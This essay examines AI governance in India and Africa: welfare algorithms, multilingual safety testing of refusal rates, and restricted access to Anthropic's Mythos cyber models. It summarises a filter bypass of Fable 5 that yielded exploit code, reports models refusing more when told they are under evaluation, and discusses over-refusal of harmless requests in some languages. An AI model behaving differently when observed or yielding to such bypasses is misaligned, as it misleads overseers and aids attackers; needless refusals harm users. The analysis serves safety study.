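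The way the office worked is more relevant. It gave families no notice, made them prove the software wrong, and let officials defer to a result they couldn't explain. A welfare office could do the same with a frontier model. Fluent explanations might make officials even more willing to defer, and because a general model can handle many kinds of paperwork, an office could automate more of its decisions. But a chatbot could also help claimants write appeals. Nobody has yet shown which effect would be larger in an Indian welfare office.

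Haryana, in the north, has had failures like Telangana's. A family database there wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, and they lost their pensions (The Reporters' Collective's *AI series*).

### Does spreading AI deepen dependence?

The justice critique also applies to plans to share AI more widely. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that a few companies and countries hold too much power over the technology, but it also called for AI to spread rapidly and for a Global AI Fund. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that this is a contradiction, because if the dominant companies supply the fund's money, models and computing power, poorer countries will get more AI and become more reliant on those companies.

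AI Now Institute's *Road To Summit Launch Essay* (2026) similarly describes an Indian government that claims to lead the Global South towards strategic autonomy while it depends on Big Tech for critical infrastructure.

McNeil is right that access and control are different goals, but a clinic without AI has neither. The criticism is strongest for gifts that work only with the donor's products. A fund could instead pay for open-weight models on local machines, or require that recipients can move their data and software to another supplier, though most of the chips would still be American. McNeil wants reforms that redistribute control over infrastructure, but concedes that the UN can't impose them.

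### Do present and future harms compete?

In *For India, the bigger test lies beyond the AI frontier* (2026), Bhumika Sharma, a researcher at a Washington think tank, rejects the choice between frontier risks and everyday ones, arguing that the two often share causes such as opacity, security failures and weak redress. A welfare office that adopts an unreliable frontier model can wrongly exclude people from benefits, and a laboratory's secrecy can leave them unable to appeal. Sharma wants public systems to log their decisions, report incidents, and give people a human official to turn to.

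Secrecy is the clearest cause shared by the harms of Samagra Vedika and the risks of frontier AI. Posidex's rights over its code kept outsiders from testing Samagra Vedika, and frontier companies decide how much of their safety evidence outsiders may see. A law that gave independent auditors access could help in both cases. India's plans for shared AI infrastructure strengthen Sharma's point, because if several schemes rely on one verification service, a single false record of death could stop both a person's pension and their rice ration.

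Other remedies address only one kind of harm. For example, a filter that blocks requests about viruses doesn't help a family without a ration card, and an appeals office can't prevent a model from escaping its developer's control.

Fear of catastrophe is also probably not the reason present harms are neglected in these countries. African governments rarely discuss loss of control at any length, and safety of every kind gets only a very small share of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. People who worry about ration cards and people who worry about superintelligence are both losing out to the push for adoption. The two groups would still have to agree on who does what. A state welfare department that can afford one new office should open one where claimants can appeal, and leave research on loss of control to national institutes.

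## Do safety protections work as well in Hindi, Telugu or Swahili as in English?

A filter that blocks requests for dangerous help has to recognise them in any language and still let ordinary requests through. In Kannada, for example, it should block a question about how to poison a neighbour's well but let a chatbot tell a farmer in Karnataka how much pesticide to spray.

A model can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Harmful help obtained in Kannada can endanger anyone, including people who don't speak it, while needless refusals mostly hurt Kannada speakers, who get a worse product than English speakers do. If a study counts only how often a model refuses harmful requests, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

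### Why English safety training may not carry over

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests and good responses to them. This training rarely happens outside English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Where it does happen, it covers only a handful of languages with plenty of digital text. Developers therefore rely on the model to apply in Telugu what it learned in English.

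In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked inside small open-weight models (7 to 8 billion parameters) for signs that this happens in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated prompts from an English set of requests that a model shouldn't answer. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each prompt in more natural local terms.

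Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. The measurement takes three steps:

1. Subtract the average position of harmless English prompts from the average position of harmful ones. The result, *r*, is the English "refusal direction".
2. Do the same for Hausa prompts to get *h*.
3. Calculate how much of the English direction is present in the Hausa one:

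retained signal = (*r* · *h*) ÷ (*r* · *r*) × 100%

The result is 100% if the two directions are identical, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they point opposite ways.

In almost every combination of model and language, less than 10% of the English signal carried over. With literal translations, the figure for Hausa in Qwen2.5 was 1%. Swahili in Llama was the exception at 27%, but the figure for Swahili in Mistral was minus 7%, so the language alone can't explain the higher result. Localised prompts gave similar results to literal ones.

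A low figure doesn't prove that the model will help with a harmful request, because the model might detect harm in Hausa in some other way. These models also break Amharic text into so many small fragments that the measurement may be distorted. But native speakers who read the models' answers found that Mistral had complied with one harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, which poor language skills can't explain. Oppong and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a shared refusal direction across languages in which models had received safety training, so safety training in Hausa or Twi might close much of the gap.

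Weak language skills can make a model look safe. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts before any extra training. But a second AI model judged 96.2% of those refusals to be low quality, and the tested model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. Often it hadn't engaged with the Hausa at all. A model that can barely write Hausa can't produce dangerous content in it, but may start to as its Hausa improves.

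### Caste and other harms that translation misses

Most multilingual tests start as English prompts. Translating an English test of hate speech into Tamil produces Tamil insults about race or religion, but not the caste insults that a Dalit student in Chennai is likely to face. Caste abuse can rely on a surname or a traditional occupation, which a translator has no reason to add. The danger of an answer also varies by country. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an answer may be low-risk in a country that controls access to biological materials and much riskier in one that doesn't.

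Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tried to fix this in *IndicSafe* with 500 prompts about South Asian harms. The prompts cover subjects including caste, religion, politics and health misinformation, and 125 are harmless controls. Native speakers translated the set into 12 languages, including Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu. Ten models answered all 6,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

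GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of the answers as unsafe and 18.4% as refusals. Nearly half the answers from Qwen1.5-7B, a small, old model, were unsafe, while 84% of Grok-3's were safe. On a question about whether one caste is superior to others, the label was "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

The headline result is that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time. This sounds worse than it is. If a model refuses a hateful request in Hindi and answers it with a safe rebuttal in Tamil, the labels differ although neither answer hurts anyone. Twelve labels also have to match. If each language independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, the chance of all 12 matching would be:

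0.84¹² ≈ 12%

The judge also introduces errors. Its agreement with human reviewers was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. IndicSafe is good evidence that answers vary by language, but it doesn't establish that speakers of any one language are unprotected. The evidence on caste is even more limited, because only 45 of the 500 prompts concern gender and caste discrimination combined.

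In a Singaporean exercise, more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries tested models for local biases in regional languages and drew out over 1,000 stereotypes about ethnicity, gender and geography, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Because participants were trying to provoke such answers, the total doesn't indicate how often an ordinary user would see one. The exercise did give developers examples that a translated American test would have missed.

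### The joint test of ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest official test. Singapore's AI safety institute led it, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including Telugu and Swahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. A third model labelled the answers, and human reviewers checked the labels.

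Safeguards worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. Even a 10-point gap can matter, because if 90% of answers were acceptable in English and 80% in Swahili, Swahili speakers would get twice as many unacceptable answers.

The average also hides differences between categories and between models. Protection was weakest against attempts to get round the safeguards. In Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers in this category only about half the time. The two models' scores in Swahili differed by up to 31 points. On privacy, however, English scored lower than the other languages, by up to 14 points.

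India didn't take part in the testing, so Canada's institute assessed Telugu, the main language of Telangana. A single native speaker reviewed the answers. Some of the prompts had been translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, and asked about people in Yokohama. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. The reviewer found some Telugu answers very hard to read and marked them as safe only because they contained nothing harmful.

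Translation can also change the request itself. Translated into Malay, a request to forge someone's handwriting became a request to copy it, which is much more innocent.

The AI judge and the human reviewer disagreed on 15.0% of Telugu answers and 18.9% of Japanese ones. The most common reason across the languages was that the judge accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave harmful information. A company that relied only on such a judge could therefore overrate its model's safety in languages its staff can't read.

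### Opposite gaps in the same language

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure in English and five Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They gave four open-weight models the same 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each language. They also varied a short note before each prompt, collecting 47,880 answers in all. Google's Gemma 4 judged the answers, and a second AI model and native speakers checked samples of its judgments.

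When the note contained no hint of a test, the models refused these shares of the prompts:

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Kannada | Harmless, English | Harmless, Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 63.8% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 93.0% | 1.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 65.8% | 2.5% | 11.1% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 77.9% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Qwen3-32B failed to refuse 38 of the 199 harmful prompts in English and 72 in Kannada, nearly twice as many. But Gemma-3-27B failed to refuse 56 in English and 14 in Kannada.

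On average, the four models refused 77.8% of harmful prompts in English, 75.1% in Kannada and 78.9% in Hindi. Individual models differed much more between English and Kannada than these averages suggest. Qwen3's refusal rate was 17 points lower in Kannada, Gemma's was 21 points higher, and the other two models' rates were between 4 and 11 points lower. A single "language gap" is therefore a poor guide for a bank in Bengaluru choosing a model. The bank needs results for that model in the languages its customers use.

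If 100 of every 10,000 requests in Kannada were harmful, Gemma would refuse 21 more of them than it would in English, but also about 1,340 more of the 9,900 harmless ones. This extra caution may be justified if the 21 requests concern weapons, but it would not be if they were mostly rude jokes and the 1,340 included questions about medicines.

These models also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. When the note described the conversation as a scored safety evaluation, Qwen3's refusal of harmful prompts rose to 91.5% in English and 88.9% in Kannada, narrowing the gap from 17 points to less than three. Across all four models, refusal of harmful prompts rose by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, while refusal of harmless prompts in the Indian languages rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. A developer could therefore find nearly equal protection across languages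 in testing even though users don't get it in everyday use.

Sarvam-M, which Sarvam adapted from a French model, had the most consistent refusal rates across languages. It refused between 77% and 80% of harmful prompts in each Indian language, compared with 82% in English. This is only weak evidence that training in Indian languages helps, because it comes from one model.

The Telugu results need extra caution. A native speaker disagreed with 68 of the judge's 320 Telugu labels, and in all 68 cases the judge had recorded a refusal but the native speaker thought the model had complied. The study also switched off reasoning in models that had a reasoning mode, and used AI translations of the harmful prompts.

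### Newer models do better

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) included more recent closed models in a test of ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. An AI model wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, each with matching harmful and harmless prompts. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. The test set has about 1,000 prompts per language. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 2,500 answers from each model, out of 100, for how well they handled safety and for the quality of their language.

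| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap between the two languages is about two points for GPT-5.6 Luna, five for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 44 for Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024. The judge comes from the same company as Luna, the top scorer, and could favour it. But favouritism would probably raise Luna's scores in both languages, so it is less likely to explain Luna's small gap.

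Language quality falls along with safety in every row. Azime and colleagues found many answers that gave no harmful help only because they were garbled or incomplete. Adapting a model to African languages wasn't enough to fix this. AfriqueQwen had such training and still scored 22 points lower on safety than in English.

This pattern complicates the argument for hosting open-weight models locally as protection against losing access to closed ones. A Nairobi hospital that replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with Gemma 4 would be switching from a model that scores 96.7 on safety in African languages to one that scores 68.5. The African results may not apply to India. IndicSafe tested closed models in Indian languages, but it used older ones, GPT-4o Mini from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025.

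### What the companies publish

The companies' own reports cover language in less detail than types of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) begins its safety results with tests on subjects such as self-harm and violence, and doesn't split those results by language. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, but these figures don't show whether both improvements apply in a language such as Marathi.

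Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, in seven languages and found minimal differences among them. Hindi was the only Indian language tested. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless answers to harmful requests and very few needless refusals overall. The Hindi result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about Kannada or Odia, which have far less digital text.

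Google DeepMind reports safety across languages as a single figure. Its model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives a change of 0.11% in "multilingual safety" from the previous model, and its card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* uses the same kind of pooled measure. A pooled figure can hide a large change in one language. If a test weighted 20 languages equally, violations in Telugu could rise by 2.2 percentage points while the pooled figure rose by only 0.11 points.

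The AI company xAI names the languages it used in testing. For the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it translated requests for help with serious crimes into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, and it reused the test for the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). None of these languages is Indian or from sub-Saharan Africa.

### A test of equal protection

A convincing test would compare both kinds of failure in each language with English, and it would set the largest acceptable difference in advance. Several of the weaknesses in these studies suggest what else it needs:

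- Native speakers write some of the prompts from scratch, so that the test covers local harms such as caste abuse. Matched translations make up the rest and allow a direct comparison with English.
- Reviewers record garbled answers and answers in the wrong language separately, and don't count them as safe refusals.
- Native speakers judge the answers, or at least check the AI judge separately in each language.
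- The prompts look like ordinary use and contain no sign of a test.
- Testers examine both the model alone and the finished product, because a failure could lie in the model or in the filters around it.
- The developer publishes every language's results, including the worst.

The Frontier Model Forum already recommends several of these steps, including reporting results by language and checking AI judges separately. Its members could start with their own system cards, especially since leading developers promised in New Delhi in February 2026 to develop evaluations for under-represented languages.

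The test also has to be large enough. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu, and the developer wants a 95% confidence interval of two points either side of the difference. The number of harmful prompts needed in each language is roughly:

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.96 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 900

Using the same prompts in both languages could reduce the margin of error somewhat. With the 199 harmful prompts that Garg and colleagues used, and refusal rates near 77%, the margin would be about plus or minus eight points. Their study was large enough to detect Qwen3's 17-point gap in Kannada, but too small to show that two languages were within two points of each other.

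### What it would cost to do better

Testing for ordinary harms would be cheap by industry standards. A developer could test 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts in each of India's 22 official languages and have three native speakers judge every answer. At three minutes each and $10 an hour, the 118,800 judgements would cost about $59,000, or 0.2% of the public support that Sarvam received for its models. Writing and translating the prompts would cost more at first, but the developer could reuse many of them if it kept them out of its training data.

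Tests on weapons and advanced cyberattacks are harder because they need reviewers who know both the language and biology or computer security, and such people are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the prompts may contain sensitive technical details, so translators need vetting and export controls may restrict who can see the material. Even with more funding, it would take time to train and vet enough Telugu-speaking specialists.

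When a test finds a weakness in one language, developers can add training examples in that language. Azime and colleagues did this with Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, and its score for telling harmful from harmless prompts in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100. The same kind of training made another model worse at identifying the type of harm, so developers would need to test again after training.

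A separate filter can be cheaper than retraining. The same researchers built one with 270 million parameters that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A small company or a public hospital could run it on modest hardware. Existing filters need care because they fail in different ways. In African languages, the Llama Guard models tended to miss harmful prompts, while several others tended to flag harmless ones. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, recommends that governments support the public datasets this kind of work depends on.

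No developer will do all this for 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. A language's priority would depend partly on how many people speak it and partly on how likely attackers are to exploit it. Hindi would almost certainly get full testing, but Wolof might get only the minimum.

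The Canadian assessment of Telugu argues that a model that hasn't been rigorously tested in Telugu should usually respond that it doesn't understand the language, which the tested models hardly ever did. A minimum standard could include this rule. It would spare Telugu speakers confident nonsense, but it would also leave them without a chatbot in their own language until somebody paid for the testing.

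## Who gets the strongest cyber models, and who can take them away?

If one chatbot refuses to help with hacking, a hacker can use another, so banks, hospitals and ministries also have to find and fix the flaws in their own software. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos models were among the best tools for this, but the company gave them only to selected organisations. India's government spent much of the year trying to get access.

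### Why attackers and defenders want the same model

Large programs contain mistakes that can let an outsider steal data or take control. A mistake that the program's makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day vulnerability. A defender who finds one writes a patch, a correction that users then have to install, while an attacker writes an exploit, code that uses the mistake to break in. Both begin by working out how the program could go wrong, so a model that is good at this helps both.

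Mythos Preview, the first of these models, found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. *The Making of a Mythos* (Pradhan, 2026), an issue brief from a defence think tank in New Delhi, reports that the successful scan used less than $50 of computing and was part of a series of scans that cost $20,000. The model also found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, needed human guidance and found 22 in a similar exercise.

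The ability to write exploits is more worrying than the ability to find flaws. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, and writing an exploit used to take experts a lot of time. Mythos Preview can write one alone, potentially within minutes or hours, while many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch after its release.

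Early access lets defenders look for flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The benefit spreads furthest when the software is widely used. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a user in Lagos can install the same free update as a user in San Francisco. But Mozilla won't check the software that an Indian state uses for ration cards, or the programs that a Mumbai bank wrote for its own loans, so somebody in India has to.

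### What slow patching costs

An invented example shows how much speed matters. Suppose a flaw becomes known, and each day attackers breach 1% of the systems that are still unpatched and unbreached. One country patches all its systems after five days and another after 30. The shares they lose are:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% and 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Now suppose that defenders in both countries learn of the flaw 20 days before any attacker does.

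| | No head start | 20-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in 5 days | 5% breached | None breached |
| Patches in 30 days | 26% breached | 10% breached |

The country that patches more slowly gains more from early access. But it would lose fewer systems if it patched in five days without early access than if it had early access and still took 30 days.

India has often been slow to patch software flaws. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware hit Indian computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Outdated systems probably also contributed to the 2022 ransomware attack on AIIMS, a large public hospital in Delhi. Pradhan adds that Indian banks have built layers of custom software around old central systems, which makes flaws slower to fix, and that a model like Mythos could find too many serious flaws for Indian institutions to handle.

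Organisations have less time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate* cites an Indian industry report which found that the average time attackers took to exploit an unknown vulnerability fell from 745 days in the 2022 financial year to 44 days in the most recent one. An organisation that took two months to install patches could usually finish before an attack in the past, but it can't count on that now.

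### Fifty partners and no Indian company

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it publicly. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to check their own software. It set aside $100 million in usage credits for the programme and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* noted that no Indian company was on the published list of participants.

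The Indian government reacted quickly. On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of banks and cybersecurity agencies and told the banks to secure their systems. The government also set up a panel led by the chairman of the State Bank of India. By the end of the month it was asking the US government to give Indian companies access, and officials said they didn't want to favour some companies over others.

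Just Security reports that the US administration resisted Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access. Pradhan thinks the administration probably feared that more users would leave too little computing power for the government's own work. If so, its resistance was partly about rationing a scarce service rather than preventing misuse.

In the meantime, India used the models it could get. *Mythos threat*, a Bloomberg report of 27 May by Roy, Bhatia and Sen, describes tests of some of the country's most sensitive software. Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker Anthropic model that anyone could buy. Infosys was particularly concerned about Finacle, its banking software, which financial firms around the world use. CERT-In, the national agency for computer security incidents, was testing the Aadhaar identity system and government logins.

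The Indian government also wanted Mythos for its own use. Officials had picked a facility to test it with sensitive data and preferred a secure installation inside India. The officials said Anthropic told them the US government would decide whether and when any country or company got the model. India's foreign ministry therefore led the talks with Washington.

### Ten days in June

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the new partners include operators and suppliers in power, water, health care and communications. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

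This looked like success for the Indian state. The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 7 June that four government bodies were understood to have received access: CERT-In, the national cybercrime centre, the agency that protects critical infrastructure, and a telecoms department unit that fights fraud. It was less clear whether Indian companies had access. The same article said talks with the largest IT firms were still under way, while Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* quoted a source who thought some firms might already have limited access for small teams.

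Anthropic then released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and both are separate from the Mythos Preview that partners had been using since April.

| Model | Available from | Intended users | Covered by the US order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners | No |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | Yes |
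| Fable 5 | 9 June | The general public, with strong filters on hacking requests | Yes |

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

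The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order didn't keep that ability from foreigners, who could get it from Moonshot.

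Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for other American and foreign partners.

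OpenAI faced similar pressure that month and limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved (Fortune, 2026). A country that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI to escape the order could therefore have had the same problem.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed only a letter to one company, not a general rule about which countries may use AI. An earlier general rule, the "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India, and controlled exports of the parameters of some closed models. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule and not enforce it.

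### What India lost

Indian state agencies probably lost access within ten days of getting it. Aryan, in *Cert-In War Room To Work On Frontier AI Models*, reported in July that the four bodies had received access and that it was halted after the US restrictions. This is puzzling, because the order didn't cover Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had offered in the June expansion. Officials and reporters mostly wrote "Mythos", so it is hard to tell whether the agencies were moving to Mythos 5 or whether Anthropic or the US government held back the older model as well. The agencies may also have had approval but not started work. Mint reported in mid-July that the government did not yet have an official licence.

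The Indian company TCS had announced a deal for 50,000 Claude licences only hours before the order. It could still use them, but only with the earlier models, Mint explained two days later. Neehar Pathare, who runs the Indian security firm 63SATS Cybertech, told Business Standard that banks and fintech companies would have to go back to older testing tools and manual reviews, so fixing a flaw would again take weeks instead of hours.

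The dates make that unlikely. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and Pathare described companies as still designing their systems around such models, so nobody can have come to depend on it for everyday patching by then. Indian companies also kept Claude Opus 4.8, the model to which Anthropic now sends requests that Fable 5's filters block. They lost an improvement they were counting on and learned how quickly they could lose access again. A suspension after a year of use would do far more damage, because staff would have stopped doing the work in other ways.

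### Did the substitutes have 60 to 70% of the capability?

On 13 July, S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, said that CERT-In was preparing for Mythos by working with other models in a "war room". Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too* quotes him as saying that CERT-In believes these models have about 60 to 70% of Mythos's capability. Mint's report of the same event gives the figure as "about 60%" and says that some of the models are open-source.

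Krishnan cited no test to support the figure, and it is unclear how CERT-In could have run one, since it had little or no time with Mythos. The figure would also depend heavily on the task. In the Firefox exercises, Opus 4.6 found about 8% as many flaws as Mythos Preview. On the flaws in the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7 did as well as Fable 5.

Even a well-measured 65% could overstate a bank's protection. If the bank's software had 100 serious flaws that Mythos could find, and the substitute found 65 of them, an attacker with a Mythos-class model would still have 35 to choose from and would need only one. Krishnan called the exercise a dry run, which describes it better than the percentage does. It was still worth doing, because each of the 65 fixes would make the bank safer against the weaker models that attackers already have, and CERT-In's staff would learn how to sort and repair the flaws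 a model finds.

### CERT-In gets access in November

In early November, officials confirmed that CERT-In had access to Mythos but didn't specify which version. The Indian Express's *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* describes small experiments on limited data. CERT-In was unwilling to run large amounts of government code through a model on servers CERT-In doesn't control. Ministry sources said that "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

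The worry is reasonable, because to check the software behind Aadhaar, CERT-In would have to send it to an American company's servers and receive back a list of its weaknesses. Anyone who stole the list could use it to attack the identity records of more than a billion people. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations. Nobody has shown that the agency can see what other customers send to the model, but an Indian official would want more than the company's assurance that it can't.

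Krishnan had argued in July that the most sensitive code must stay on machines in India. Running the model there would also make it harder for the US government to switch off. But it would put a copy of the model's parameters abroad, where a spy might steal them, and Anthropic might no longer be able to see how people used the model. The United States therefore has most reason to refuse the arrangement that would best protect India from a cut-off. A sealed machine that neither side could fully control might be a compromise, though both governments would have to trust whoever built it.

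CERT-In's access also doesn't directly help the companies that write most of the software. If Infosys still can't use Mythos, it would have to rely on CERT-In to test Finacle or wait for a public model of similar strength.

### Should anyone restrict access at all?

Anthropic's case for keeping Mythos from the public is that it can't yet stop criminals from misusing the model without also blocking many legitimate users. Finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so a strict filter blocks both. Anthropic wrote in June that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model at Mythos's level to the general public. Limiting access to a small number of vetted users gives defenders time until such safeguards exist. Anthropic thought many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, and that some might release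 them without safeguards.

A small group of users who were not on the list got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors on the day of the announcement. The model's lead over others may also have been brief. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber skills, and ordinary subscribers could use it by May, though OpenAI restricted its more advanced cyber features.

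Pradhan mainly objects that a private company chose which other private companies to protect, under no law or treaty. Nearly all of them were American firms that already had good defences, and outsiders could not appeal. This is a fair criticism of the selection, but it doesn't justify a public release, which would have helped criminals carry out attacks in the same week that it helped Indian banks.

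The case for restricting foreigners in particular is weaker, because nationality is a crude test of who will misuse a model. The June order shut out an analyst at CERT-In just as it shut out a criminal, and it made no exception for agencies that Anthropic had already vetted. A government might still worry that a foreign agency would use Mythos to spy, since it is difficult to check how an agency abroad uses a model. But the United States was reportedly using the model for its own offensive operations, so other countries could reasonably suspect that safety was not the only reason for the order.

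Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. Such a law in the US would have spared users a shutdown on a Friday evening, but it would not necessarily help India. After the order, Anthropic promised the US government early access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and staff for joint research. A vetted foreign agency would benefit from a more modest commitment, such as a month's notice before it loses a model it relies on, except in an emergency.

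### Prakash's case for open-source defence

The technology lawyer Pranesh Prakash thinks India shouldn't have been asking for Mythos in the first place. Prakash (2026), in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, published in April, argues as follows:

1. Smaller open models can do much of what made Mythos famous. The security firm Aisle reproduced many of its published findings with them, and a group of researchers used Kimi K2.5 to find ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome.
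2. Most successful attacks use flaws that people already know about and haven't patched, so finding new ones is not the main problem.
3. Defenders have to scan huge amounts of code continually. A cheap model that they can modify and run at scale is more useful for this than the best model in small quantities.
4. AI makes secret code less safe, because models can now read the compiled version that a company ships to customers. Attackers can study it, but outsiders can't easily repair it. With open-source software, anyone can find a flaw and fix it.
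5. Washington can withdraw an American model whenever its foreign policy changes.
6. India should therefore put its effort into open-source software and open models that it can run itself.

The fifth step came true within seven weeks. The second was also largely borne out in the autumn, when attackers hit Indian lenders, fintech firms and cryptocurrency exchanges. In an advisory of 4 November, CERT-In named the group "Crafty Falcon" and found that it used publicly available AI tools, according to Business Standard's *China-linked tools used in AI-driven cyberattacks on Indian financial firms*. One of the tools, ARTEX, was made in China and had also been used in attacks on South Korean banks.

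An official warning the day before had described attackers getting in through unpatched software and badly configured servers (Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers*). The Indian Express' *CERT-In flags ‘Crafty Falcon’ AI hacking campaign targeting Indian fintech firms* reported that some firms had acted on an October alert but hadn't finished the repairs, and the attackers returned to target them. In one theft that month, two Mumbai lenders lost about $2 million in more than 700 transfers over two days. CERT-In hasn't said whether Crafty Falcon was responsible. A model better at finding flaws would have done little for a firm that had been warned and had fixed only part of the problem.

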